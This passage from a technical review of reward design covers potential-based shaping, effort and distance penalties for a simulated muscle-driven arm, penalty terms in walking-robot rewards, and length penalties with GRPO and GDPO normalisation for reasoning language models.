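With w_t, w_e and D all equal to 1, the best reach takes one second. Adding a distance penalty with w_d = 2 doubles the penalty for each extra second of reaching and shortens the best reach to 0.71 seconds. It also triples the penalty for standing still until the four-second deadline, from 4 to 12, so the effort weight at which the arm stops moving rises from 4 to 18. The potential-based version, with Φ set to zero at the end, would change neither the best reach time nor the effort weight at which the arm stops moving.

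Designers may want these side effects. If an arm stands still because the effort penalty is too large, the goal has to change, since shaping that preserves the goal cannot get the arm moving. In tracking tasks, staying close to the target at every step is already part of the goal. The plain penalty is also easier to implement because it needs no special rule for the end of an episode.

Potential-based rewards can have the wrong sign when the agent moves in small steps. Müller and Kudenko show that with a positive potential, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential earns a negative reward. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 1 per cent of the current potential. With a negative potential, such as minus the distance to the target, small steps away from the target can earn a positive reward.

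Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared the two forms on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed. They added guidance terms for staying upright, keeping the body at a set height, and moving the legs symmetrically, then judged each policy by the original reward without these terms. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was easier to tune because the weights mattered much less.

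Jeon and colleagues had to drop γ from the shaping formula to get stable training, while the learning algorithm still discounted. This technically breaks the guarantee, but the effect is probably small. In a long episode, what remains is equivalent to the plain guidance term multiplied by 1 − γ, or one hundredth of its weight at their discount factor of 0.99. Their results suggest that an approximate version of the theorem can still make balancing much easier, although they come from one robot and one training set-up.

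### Shaping in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving publications and were confident that 13 shaped their reward, while two more arguably did. They acknowledge that this classification is partly subjective, because few designers write down the true goal. The shaping terms rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are usually signs of good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

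Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely. None explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policies. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, by Jaritz and colleagues, reported that its racing car did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the centre of the track.

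Separating the true reward from shaping matters when a designer sets weights. If fuel use and collisions are both real concerns and are weighted correctly, accepting more of one to reduce the other can be an improvement. Giving up safety to stay closer to the center of the lane is a loss, unless lane position matters in itself. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting the return both with and without shaping.

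There seems to be no later count to compare with theirs, so it is hard to say how much practice in driving has changed. Research on the method is active. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds the potential using a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving the potential during training. The guarantee can survive such changes, but Bahrpeyma points out that each reward must use the potential in force when the agent left one state and the potential in force when it reached the next. An algorithm that stores old experience and later updates only one of these two potentials breaks the cancellation.

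*Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains policies for simulated robot tasks with a reward for success plus a potential that a model computes from images. According to the paper, the guarantee does not apply because the images show only part of the state. This may be stricter than necessary, since the potentials cancel as long as each moment has the same potential on arrival as on departure. *PGPO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act over several turns, using differences in potential to determine which turns deserve credit.

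Outside this line of research, it is still easy to find shaping that isn't guaranteed to preserve the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward functions written by language models and states that they lack this guarantee, partly because they leave out the discount correction. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a robotics paper, gives one reason designers hesitate to use guaranteed shaping: it remains difficult to find a potential that leads to good behaviour efficiently. Some designers instead remove the guidance before training ends, so that the final stage uses only the terms they chose to keep. The highway simulation in the previous section does this with its reward for progress.

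## What does each term do to learned movement?

A reward function determines which policies are best, but only training shows what an agent learns from it. Selder and colleagues trained 517 policies for their muscle-driven arm and used more than 450 of them to test the bonus, distance and effort terms in three tasks. The tasks were pressing a button, holding the fingertip inside a sphere for half a second (pointing), and following a moving sphere for ten seconds (tracking).

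The outcome of training also depends on the random numbers a neural network starts with. Selder and colleagues therefore repeated training seven times for many of the button-pressing rewards and three times for most of the rewards in the other two tasks. They trained only once with each reward that lacked a distance term, partly because the early results without one were poor. They then tested each policy on the same targets in five episodes, which makes 50 trials in button pressing and pointing.

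### Removing terms from the arm's reward

Without any effort term, the arm behaved as follows.

| Terms in the reward | Button pressing | Pointing | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | usually presses one of the four buttons, moves erratically for the rest | reaches only targets near its starting position | follows accurately |
| Distance only | goes to the right button but touches it from the side | hovers at the edge of the target | stays close but trembles |
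| Distance and bonus | succeeds almost every time | succeeds in at least 90 per cent of trials | stays close but sometimes slips out of the sphere |

In button pressing and pointing, either term alone gave a success rate below 25 per cent. Increasing the bonus didn't help when it was the only term, presumably because an agent that almost never presses three of the buttons almost never collects it. In tracking, the arm can collect the bonus at every step, so it earns something for briefly crossing the sphere and more for staying longer. The bonus therefore also guides the arm.

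The distance-only policies learned to identify the correct button and move to it. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* describes touching the button from the side as a suboptimal strategy, since it does not end the episode early. But with this reward, the arm may gain little by pressing. A correct press immediately starts the next of the ten trials, usually with a new button to reach. A finger resting against the current button receives almost no distance penalty and can stay there until the four seconds run out.

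This may also explain why success was low with a bonus weight of 0.25 and high with 0.5. Suppose the next reach takes half a second, or ten steps, at an average distance penalty of 0.06 per step, for a total penalty of 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, postponing that reach by three seconds reduces its discounted penalty to 0.33. The arm therefore gains 0.27 by waiting, which is slightly more than a bonus of 0.25 but much less than one of 0.5. This example uses illustrative numbers and leaves out the later trials, but a bonus has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by leaving the task unfinished.

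Selder and colleagues found the same pattern in two further tasks. In the first, an arm typing on a keyboard got at most 10 per cent of characters wrong with both terms and more than 75 per cent wrong with either one alone. With only the distance term, it sometimes tried to press the keys from below. In the second, the arm used a joystick to park a toy car. This reward needed two distance terms, one from finger to joystick and one from car to parking space. With both distance terms and a bonus, the arm always succeeded. It succeeded in 40 per cent of episodes without the bonus, and never with bonuses alone.

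### The shape of the distance term

Of the three distance functions from the first section, the plain distance did best in button pressing. With a bonus included, it gave at least 96 per cent success whichever effort term Selder and colleagues added. The squared distance made the arm considerably slower, which is consistent with a penalty that almost vanishes near the target. The exponential distance worked well with some effort terms and badly with others.

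Part of this difference may come from the terms' effective weights. When the finger moves from 30 to 20 centimetres away, the plain distance penalty falls by 0.1 per step and the exponential one by only 0.0085. Both had a weight of 1, so the plain version rewarded that movement about twelve times as much. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* suggests a similar explanation for one of the effort terms, with which the arm moved on from the old button under the plain distance penalty but stayed there under the other two distance functions.

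The distance function also changed unspecified details of the movement. When the reward used the squared or exponential version and had no effort term, the arm pressed the red button with the part of the index finger nearest the hand and often needed several attempts. In the tracking task, arms trained on the plain distance tended to stay to the left of the sphere, while those trained on the squared distance tended to stay to the right.

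Confirming small differences between these functions requires repeated training runs. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* reported 60 policies, one per setting, and found the exponential distance best in most conditions. The later study, which used repeated runs, ranked the plain distance first.

### Four ways to penalise effort

The four effort terms from the first section have these formulas:

DC = c₁·‖u‖²
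CTC = c₁·‖u‖² + c₂·‖rate of change of torque‖²
JAC = c₁·‖u‖² + c₂·‖joint acceleration‖²
EJK = (c₁·mean muscle signal + c₂·jerk + c₃·work) / (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

Here u is the list of signals to the 26 muscles, and ‖u‖² is the sum of their squares. Squaring favours sharing the load, because one muscle at full signal contributes 1 to the sum, whereas two at half signal contribute 0.25 each, or 0.5 together. EJK averages the signals without squaring, so it penalises both choices equally. Torque is the turning force at a joint, and work here is torque times joint speed, added up over the shoulder and elbow.

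The inner coefficients also affect learned movement. For JAC, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* used 0.0198 for muscle signals and 0.0000667 for acceleration. With the acceleration coefficient ten times larger, the hand stayed near the middle of the four buttons and pressed only one.

With a large enough weight, each effort term limited the arm's movement differently. Under CTC, the arm did not move at all. Under JAC, it rose but stayed straight, because bending it requires joint acceleration. Under DC, it bent and lifted towards the buttons but stopped below them, perhaps because holding it higher takes a stronger muscle signal. Under EJK, it reached only the lower buttons.

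None of the effort terms could replace the bonus or the distance term. An arm trained on distance and effort mostly touched the buttons from the side or failed to reach them. In button pressing and pointing, Selder and colleagues tested bonus and effort without distance only with EJK as the effort term, and the arm stayed still. In tracking, where the bonus provides guidance, the same combination worked with three of the four effort terms but failed with JAC.

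### How precise do the weights have to be?

Selder and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. They used the exponential distance and, for button pressing, baseline weights of 8 for the bonus and 1 for each other term.

Without an effort term, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave 100 per cent success, but large bonuses slowed learning. Training converged after 12 million steps with a weight of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. In tracking, any weight from 0.125 to 1 worked well, while a weight of 8 did worse than no bonus.

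The distance weight had a similarly wide workable range. Without an effort term, varying it from 0.1 to 10 hardly affected success, although with low weights the arm sometimes tapped a button with the back of the hand and took longer. When the reward included JAC or CTC, low distance weights could make the arm fail.

The tested effort weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. Success began to fall at a weight of about 2 or higher, depending on the effort term, and above 10 the arm could no longer do the task with JAC, CTC or EJK. DC tolerated the widest range. With weights below 0.2, the arm could get stuck in awkward habits, such as struggling with the red button. Reducing the effort weight did not reliably make the arm faster.

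These sweeps overlap because only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best. Lowering the distance weight is therefore equivalent to raising the other two by the same factor. For example, a distance weight of 0.1, an effort weight of 1 and a bonus of 8 are equivalent to weights of 1, 10 and 80. Consistent with this, Selder and colleagues observed similar failures in tracking when the distance weight was very low and when the effort weight was very high.

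The effort terms are also hard to compare with one another, because a weight of 1 multiplies quantities with different units and inner coefficients. DC may tolerate large weights because of its form, or because the same movement produces a smaller penalty under DC than under the others. A fairer test would first scale the four terms to give equal penalties for a typical movement.

Within these limits, the sweeps are good evidence that a designer of such a task does not need one exact set of weights. Success rate is a coarse measure, though, because a policy that presses every button with the back of the hand can score 100 per cent. Selder and colleagues relied on videos to find such cases.

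### Does an arm need an effort term?

Selder and colleagues conclude that their arm could do without an effort term. They cite *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity* (2021), in which Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues trained an arm to point at targets without an effort or distance term. The reward was −1 for every hundredth of a second until the arm reached the target.

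To help the arm find the target at all, Fischer and colleagues started with target spheres 60 centimetres across. They regularly tested the policy on 30 episodes, shrinking the spheres by one centimetre if it succeeded in more than 90 per cent and enlarging them by one centimetre if it succeeded in fewer than 70 per cent. By the end, the arm consistently reached targets about two centimetres across.

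The simulated arm was tested against two regularities of human movement. Under Fitts's law, movement time increases linearly with the difficulty of the task, and a straight line accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in median movement time between difficulty levels. The two-thirds power law describes how people slow down in tight curves when they draw. Speed is proportional to ρ^(1−β), where ρ is the radius of the curve and β is close to 2/3. When the arm traced an ellipse, β was 0.65, and the law explained 71 per cent of the variation. The finger also sped up and slowed down smoothly, as a person's does.

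Although the reward did not penalise effort, the simulation still discouraged violent movement. Fischer and colleagues added random noise to the control signals, and part of this noise grew in proportion to the signal. A stronger signal makes the finger faster but less accurate, so a rushed movement tends to miss a small target and lose time. They also capped the torque at each joint, using the largest values they had estimated from one person's movements. They consider this more plausible than an explicit penalty because it is unclear whether the brain could compute quantities such as jerk and add them up during a movement.

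In *Generating Realistic Arm Movements in Reinforcement Learning*, Charaja, Wochner and colleagues (2024) tested noise and effort terms separately on an arm with two joints and six muscles that moved in a vertical plane. They compared a reward for speed alone with the same reward plus noise, plus effort terms, and plus both. Selder and colleagues later adopted the same combination of effort terms, with coefficients of 1, 8 and 1, as EJK.

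Charaja and colleagues also varied what counted as reaching the target. In one version, the hand only had to get there. In the second it also had to be moving slowly, and in the third it had to have low acceleration as well. With four target sizes, this made 48 agents, each trained once. They scored the movements on four features of human reaching:

- how straight the path was
- how closely the speed profile resembled a bell curve
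- whether opposing muscles fired in the three phases typical of people, in which one muscle starts the movement, its opponent brakes it, and the first becomes active again
- how well movement times fitted Fitts's law

They conclude that noise and effort terms together, with the strictest definition of success, gave the most realistic movement. The speed profiles support this. On a scale where 1 is a perfect bell shape, that combination averages 0.94 over the four target sizes. With the same definition of success, the arm trained for speed alone averages 0.89. Adding only effort terms lowers the average to 0.88, and adding only noise lowers it to 0.82.

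The other three measures hardly distinguish the versions, as Charaja and colleagues acknowledge. All paths were roughly straight, and all movement times fitted Fitts's law well, though the winning combination had the lowest correlation of the twelve, at 0.929. Each agent was trained only once, so a gain of 0.05 in the speed profile could be partly luck.

Changing the definition of success had a much clearer effect on realism than adding an effort term. When the hand only had to reach the target, it did not slow nearly to a stop there, and the three-phase muscle pattern appeared in only three of 16 agents. When the hand also had to be slow on arrival, the pattern appeared in all 16.

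The three studies differ in ways that make their conclusions easier to reconcile.

| | Fischer and colleagues | Charaja and colleagues | Selder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 7 directions of joint movement, no individual muscles | 2 joints, 6 muscles | 5 directions of joint movement, 26 muscles |
| Help in finding the target | targets that shrink during training | a special exploration method | distance term |
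| Measures | Fitts's law, power law, speed profile | path, speed profile, muscle pattern, Fitts's law | success, speed, tracking accuracy, videos |

An arm can evidently learn to reach, press and point without an effort term if something else guides it to the target. Noise and a requirement to stop can produce several features of human movement. It is much less certain whether an effort term makes the muscle activity itself more realistic. This matters to a designer who wants to predict fatigue, because two policies with the same success rate and speed can tire the muscles very differently. An arm with 26 muscles has many more ways to waste effort than one with six, so results from the simpler arms may not apply to it.

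### What the penalties in a walking robot's reward are for

A walking robot can damage itself, so its designer has more to penalise. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small two-legged robot with a reward of 16 terms. Four are positive, for matching the commanded speed (weight 2), turning at the commanded rate (1), lifting the feet (1) and stepping in a regular pattern (0.75). The other twelve are penalties, including these:

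| Penalty on | Weight |
|---|---|
| change between one action and the next | 0.15 |
| size of the action | 0.125 |
| torque at the joints | 0.002 |
| acceleration of the joints | 0.000025 |
| speed of a foot while it touches the ground | 2 |
| tilting of the body | 5 |
| moving a joint past its limit | 10 |
| contact with the arm, body or head | 10 |

The penalty on changing actions discourages jitter. A policy typically chooses new target angles for the joints many times a second, and nothing else stops it from alternating between two extremes. A simulated motor may follow such commands when a real one can't. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), another paper on legged robots, gives the usual formula, a weight times ‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖², where a_t is the current action. Most papers call this penalty the action rate. The miniature humanoid's table lists it as "action smoothness" and uses "action rate"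 for the size of the action, so a designer who copies weights has to check the formulas as well as the names.

The torque penalty discourages forceful movements. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot, sums the squared torques across the joints. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) penalises only torque above half of each joint's reference value, so ordinary movements are not penalised.

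An energy penalty usually multiplies torque by joint speed, which gives mechanical power, while a torque penalty uses torque alone. A robot standing with bent knees needs torque to hold itself up, but it uses no mechanical power because its joints don't move. Only the torque penalty therefore favours straighter legs when the robot stands still. The miniature humanoid's reward has no energy term. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) includes one, along with a penalty for torques near the limits of the waist, ankle and hip motors.

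Foot penalties address several problems. The penalty in the table discourages a foot from sliding while it is on the ground. *FT-WBC* also penalises contact forces above a threshold, so that the robot does not stamp. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* adds a penalty for having no foot on the ground, which discourages hopping during normal walking.

A term's weight is a poor guide to how much the term matters. If a joint of the miniature humanoid accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, its penalty is 200 × 0.000025 = 0.005. A foot that slips at 0.1 metres per second gets a penalty of 0.2, which is only 40 times as large, although its weight is 80,000 times as large. *CLOT* (2026), which trains a humanoid to copy a person's movements, uses weights from 160 for keeping the feet in the air long enough down to 0.0001 for exceeding a torque limit. It also has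 a second, similarly named torque-limit penalty with a weight of 10.

### Which penalties can a robot do without?

To test whether a robot needs every term in its reward, Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, removed terms one at a time and trained again. Their simulated robot, a model of the four-legged ANYmal, had to complete an obstacle course. They trained four policies with the full reward and calculated the range in which another such policy's results should fall with 90 per cent probability. For the course completion rate, that range starts at 87 per cent.

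| Term removed | Course completed (%) | Average squared torque |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87 or more | 14,526–15,990 |
| change of action | 0.2 | 16,136 |
| torque | 1.2 | 31,588 |
| collisions | 44.9 | 17,535 |
| reward for trotting | 65.8 | 14,300 |
| change of torque | 89.5 | 14,996 |
| joint acceleration | 92.0 | 16,677 |
| stumbling | 92.8 | 16,148 |

When either the penalty on changing actions or the penalty on torque was removed, the robot almost never finished. According to Gagné-Labelle and colleagues, one cannot replace the other because two successive actions that push a leg hard in the same direction barely differ, so only the torque penalty discourages them.

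The action penalty may also have helped learning itself. During training, each action includes some randomness, and more randomness makes successive actions differ more, so a penalty on the difference also limits the randomness. This is a guess, but it fits another of their results. When they removed their usual cap on the randomness, completion fell to 64 per cent and the average squared torque rose to 24,852.

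Removing the penalty on joint acceleration or the one on change of torque did not reduce completion. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues attribute this to the penalties' small weights, since the weight on change of torque is a million times smaller than the one on change of action. That argument is incomplete without the typical size of each term, because squared torques and accelerations can be very large. Without the acceleration penalty, torque did rise above the expected range. They also report a significant effect on torque from removing the change-of-torque penalty, but the value in their table lies inside the range.

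Each policy in this experiment had only 5,000 rounds of training, compared with 20,000 for the longest run, and the other weights stayed the same when a term was removed. A robot that fails without the torque penalty might succeed if the designer increased the action penalty. The results show which terms this reward depended on, but they don't show that every walking robot needs them.

The robot trained by Gagné-Labelle and colleagues ran on average 41 per cent faster than commanded. They think the cause is one of the terms they kept, which rewards movement towards the next goal. A robot that exceeds the commanded speed still gets full reward from this term if it heads almost straight for the goal.

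### One energy penalty and three gaits

Earlier work had shown that a much shorter reward can be enough. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, started from a finding about horses, which change gait as they speed up because each gait uses the least energy in its own range of speeds. They wanted to know whether a robot would discover the same gaits if it had to save energy. At each step, a robot with four legs and 12 motors received

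r = 20·v_target − 20·|v − v_target| − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)² − 0.04·power

The first term is a bonus for staying upright. Power is the sum of torque times joint speed over the 12 motors. Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same reward weights. At 0.375 metres per second, the robot walked, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonal legs moving together, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The policies produced the same gaits on a real robot.

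Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency at all three speeds, which wastes energy and could burn out real motors. The energy term also served the purpose of several other terms, since torque, change in torque, foot slip, joint speed and action size all fell during training even though the reward had no terms for them.

The formula also shows why the energy weight did not have to be precise. A robot that stands still loses 20·v_target for missing the target speed and gains the same amount for staying upright, so its reward is zero. If it moves straight ahead at speed v, up to the target, its reward is 20·v − 0.04·power. Moving is therefore better as long as it takes less than 500 joules per metre. Fu and colleagues report about 31 for walking, 41 for trotting and 91 for bouncing, presumably in joules. At those values, the energy weight could be five times larger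 and even bouncing would still earn more than standing still. Because the upright bonus grows with the target speed, standing still earns zero at every target speed, so the same weight could work for all three gaits.

The energy term was not enough by itself. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits, and the robot learned normal ones only on slightly uneven terrain. Uneven ground makes a robot lift its feet, so the terrain replaced a reward term for doing so. Fu and colleagues also tried to train a single policy for all speeds with the same kind of reward, but it learned only to walk and trot, although trotting at high speed wastes energy. They got all three gaits from one policy by first having it imitate the three specialised policies. Training may therefore find only two gaits even if the best policy under the reward uses three.

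For very rough ground, where hard impacts can quickly damage the robot, Fu and colleagues suggest adding penalties, such as one on impacts. Such additions, along with tasks that involve arms as well as legs, may partly explain why newer reward tables are still long. We can't tell from an experiment on one four-legged robot how many of the 12 penalties in a table like the miniature humanoid's an energy term could replace.

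### Raising the penalties gradually

Even in Fu and colleagues' experiment, the robot first learned to stand still and only later began to walk. Like the untrained cars in the driving studies, an untrained robot does better at first by not moving, and with many penalties it may never start walking. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its robot could learn to ignore the reward for following commands and stand still, because this kept several penalties low.

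Its remedy was to multiply all penalties by a factor k:

r = r_velocity − k·r_penalties

The factor starts at 0 and rises slowly to 1 during training. The robot first learns to follow the commanded speed in any way it can, and then has to do so more smoothly and with less effort. The method comes from *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which trained a policy for the ANYmal robot in simulation and then ran it on the real robot. ANYmal followed commands more accurately than it had with the best earlier controller and used less mechanical power, 78 watts compared with 97.

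A fixed schedule raises k regardless of how well the robot is doing. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to make contact with the right places in the right order, ties some penalties to progress instead. Its penalty scale starts at zero and increases with the difficulty level. A robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten stages in an episode and down if it completes fewer than five, so the penalties shrink again for a struggling robot. A schedule can also apply to a single term. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* lists a penalty on arm actions whose weight goes from 0.01 to 0.5, while most of its other weights have a single value.

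Knox and colleagues' proposal for collision penalties follows the same idea. But if the final penalties are so high that even a skilled robot does better by standing still, increasing them gradually only postpones the problem. In the constant-speed example, no schedule would keep the arm moving once its effort weight passed the limit.

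## What happens when a language model is rewarded for being right and for being brief?

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning before answering. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes computing time. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open model used in many of the experiments below, averages about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and about 13,200 on AIME, a harder American school competition. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) report these counts in *DLER*, where they then train the model to write much less.

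During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A correct answer earns a completion bonus of 1. A length penalty serves as the effort term. The model receives its reward once, when the text ends, so the return equals that reward. The designer has two terms to balance, compared with 16 for the miniature humanoid.

### Ways to charge for length

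The simplest penalty is a fixed price λ (lambda) for every token:

reward = correct − λ·tokens

Suppose a model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 for each token it writes. The reward for a correct answer then offsets the penalty for 200 tokens. Because the penalty also applies to wrong answers, a short wrong answer loses less reward than a long one.

Other designers charge only for correct answers. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, use

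reward = correct × (1 − 0.01·tokens)

A wrong answer now gets a reward of 0 whatever its length, but a correct answer of more than 100 tokens gets a negative reward, so it scores below a wrong one. This hardly matters for the school arithmetic in the study, where one trained model averages 26 tokens of written reasoning. The same formula would work very badly for AIME, where correct solutions usually take far more than 100 tokens.

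Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by measuring length against other correct answers to the same question:

reward = correct × (1 − α·σ((tokens − mean) / spread))

The mean and the spread (the standard deviation) are taken over the lengths of those correct answers, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90, one a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95. As long as α is below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Because the penalty depends on relative length, it is no larger for a question that takes 5,000 tokens to solve than for one that takes 50.

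The last form is a cut-off, which Liu and colleagues set at 4,000 tokens in *DLER*. An answer that is unfinished by then earns no reward. Every correct answer within the limit earns the same reward, so the reward itself doesn't favour 1,000 tokens over 3,000. Training also takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to finish its longest answers.

### A price that cost too much accuracy

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, with a fixed length penalty of 0.005. They tested it on four sets of arithmetic word problems, before this training and after 50 steps. The last two columns convert their results into reward.

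| Test | Mean tokens | Accuracy (%) | Value of tokens saved | Cost of lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 → 29.4 | 53.9 → 35.6 | 0.245 | 0.183 |
| GSM-Hard | 97.3 → 39.5 | 15.3 → 8.1 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| SVAMP | 40.1 → 16.6 | 64.3 → 54.3 | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| MultiArith | 41.3 → 17.7 | 97.8 → 83.9 | 0.118 | 0.139 |

On GSM8K, the model saved 49 tokens per answer, which added 0.245 to its average reward, and lost accuracy, which subtracted 0.183. The average reward rose, so training did what the formula specified. But the formula made one percentage point of accuracy worth two tokens, and few designers would agree to that if it were stated explicitly. At a length penalty below about 0.0037 per token, the same change would have lowered the average reward.

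That break-even length penalty ranges from 0.0012 on GSM-Hard to 0.0059 on MultiArith. It is lowest on the hardest test because a model that solves only 15 per cent of the problems loses little accuracy by writing less. A fixed penalty therefore rewards shortening most where the model mostly fails, which is the opposite of allowing longer answers to hard questions.

Xie and colleagues use this result to argue for their own method, under the heading that a length penalty "is not enough". They report only one penalty weight, which makes the evidence weaker than they suggest. But the choice of weight can't fully explain the result on MultiArith, because the model's reward there ended lower than it started. The reward was still slightly above its starting value at step 30, so the drop below that value came in the last 20 steps. The training algorithm may have contributed.

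### How group normalisation distorts a weight

Xie and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or 16. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing answers with each other means the designer doesn't have to train a second network to predict the return.

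The division causes trouble when a group differs only in length. Suppose all four answers to a question are correct and have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. At a price of λ per token, their rewards are 1 − 100λ, 1 − 200λ, 1 − 300λ and 1 − 400λ. The mean is 1 − 250λ and the standard deviation is about 129λ. The shortest answer is 150λ above the mean, so its advantage is

150λ / 129λ = 1.16

The size of the length penalty cancels out, so the four advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16 whether the penalty per token is a hundredth or a millionth. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so an extremely small penalty eventually loses its effect.) A group with two correct and two wrong answers and no length penalty has advantages of 0.87 and −0.87. The first group therefore pushes the model towards brevity at least as strongly as the second pushes it towards correctness.

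When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the size of the length penalty still matters. Suppose two correct answers have 300 and 400 tokens and two wrong ones have 100 and 200. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the correct answers earn 0.7 and 0.6 and the wrong ones earn −0.1 and −0.2, so the model learns mainly to be correct. With a penalty of 0.005, both pairs earn −0.5 and −1, so the group gives no signal about correctness.

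How much a length penalty counts thus depends on how often the model gets a whole group right, which the designer does not choose and changes during training. This fits the drop on MultiArith. The model started at 97.8 per cent there, so nearly every group on such questions would be all correct, and the pressure to shorten would be at full strength whatever the penalty's weight. Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

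### Normalising each term separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault. Its example has two answers scored on two terms, each worth 0 or 1, such as correctness and staying within a length limit. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, so the model learns no more from an answer that satisfies both terms than from an answer that satisfies one.

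The remedy is to normalise each term within the group, multiply it by its weight, and then add the terms. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so they do not grow with the number of terms. Before that step, the better answer in the two cases above has an advantage of 0.71 in one and 1.41 in the other.

This also fixes the problem in the four-answer example. The length term still gives 1.16 to the shortest answer, but the weight is now applied after the division, so halving the weight halves the push towards brevity relative to other questions in the batch.

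The method of Liu and colleagues doesn't remove every collapse. With equal weights, it still gives zero advantages to three answers that each earn a total of 1, two of them from the first term and one from the second. The first term contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the second contributes exactly the opposite, so the advantages are zero, as they are in GRPO. Liu and colleagues use this example themselves, but state that their method gives these answers non-zero advantages.

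Separate normalisation also distorts the rewards, because it magnifies whatever is rare in a group. If 15 of 16 answers stay within the length limit, each of them gets 0.25 from the length term and the one that runs over gets −3.75. Suppose half the answers are correct, including the long one. The long correct answer then totals about −2.8, while a short wrong answer totals about −0.7. Even though the two terms have equal weights, training pushes the model away from the long correct answer far more strongly than from a short wrong one.

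The mathematics experiments are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives their results on AIME.

| Model | | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy (%) | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | over the limit (%) | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
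| DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy (%) | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | over the limit (%) | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | accuracy (%) | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | over the limit (%) | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Across three models and five tests, GDPO produced fewer answers over the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten and less accurate in four. Brevity improved more consistently than accuracy, as one would expect if GDPO works partly by making the length term stronger. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a difference of three percentage points is about one question. On that test, all three models remained less accurate than before the training.

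The evidence for GDPO is stronger in a second experiment, in which models learned to call software tools. Liu and colleagues repeated each run five times. With GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 32.8 per cent of cases and used the required format in 80.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. They also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as other researchers had proposed for different reasons, and that model never produced the correct format. This is possibly because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without rescaling the format counted for very little. Liu and colleagues don't report trying a larger weight on format, which would have been the obvious way to test this explanation.

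### When one term is much easier than the other

Staying under 4,000 tokens is easier to learn than solving olympiad problems. In the mathematics experiment, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned to earn the full length reward within roughly 100 of 500 steps under either algorithm, and its correctness fell during that time. Correctness then recovered with GDPO, but it recovered less with GRPO and started to decline again after about 400 steps.

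Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for the 7B model to test whether training would favour correctness. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed little, and the number of AIME answers over the length limit rose clearly only at 0.25. They conclude that a model often maximises the easy term regardless of the assigned weights.

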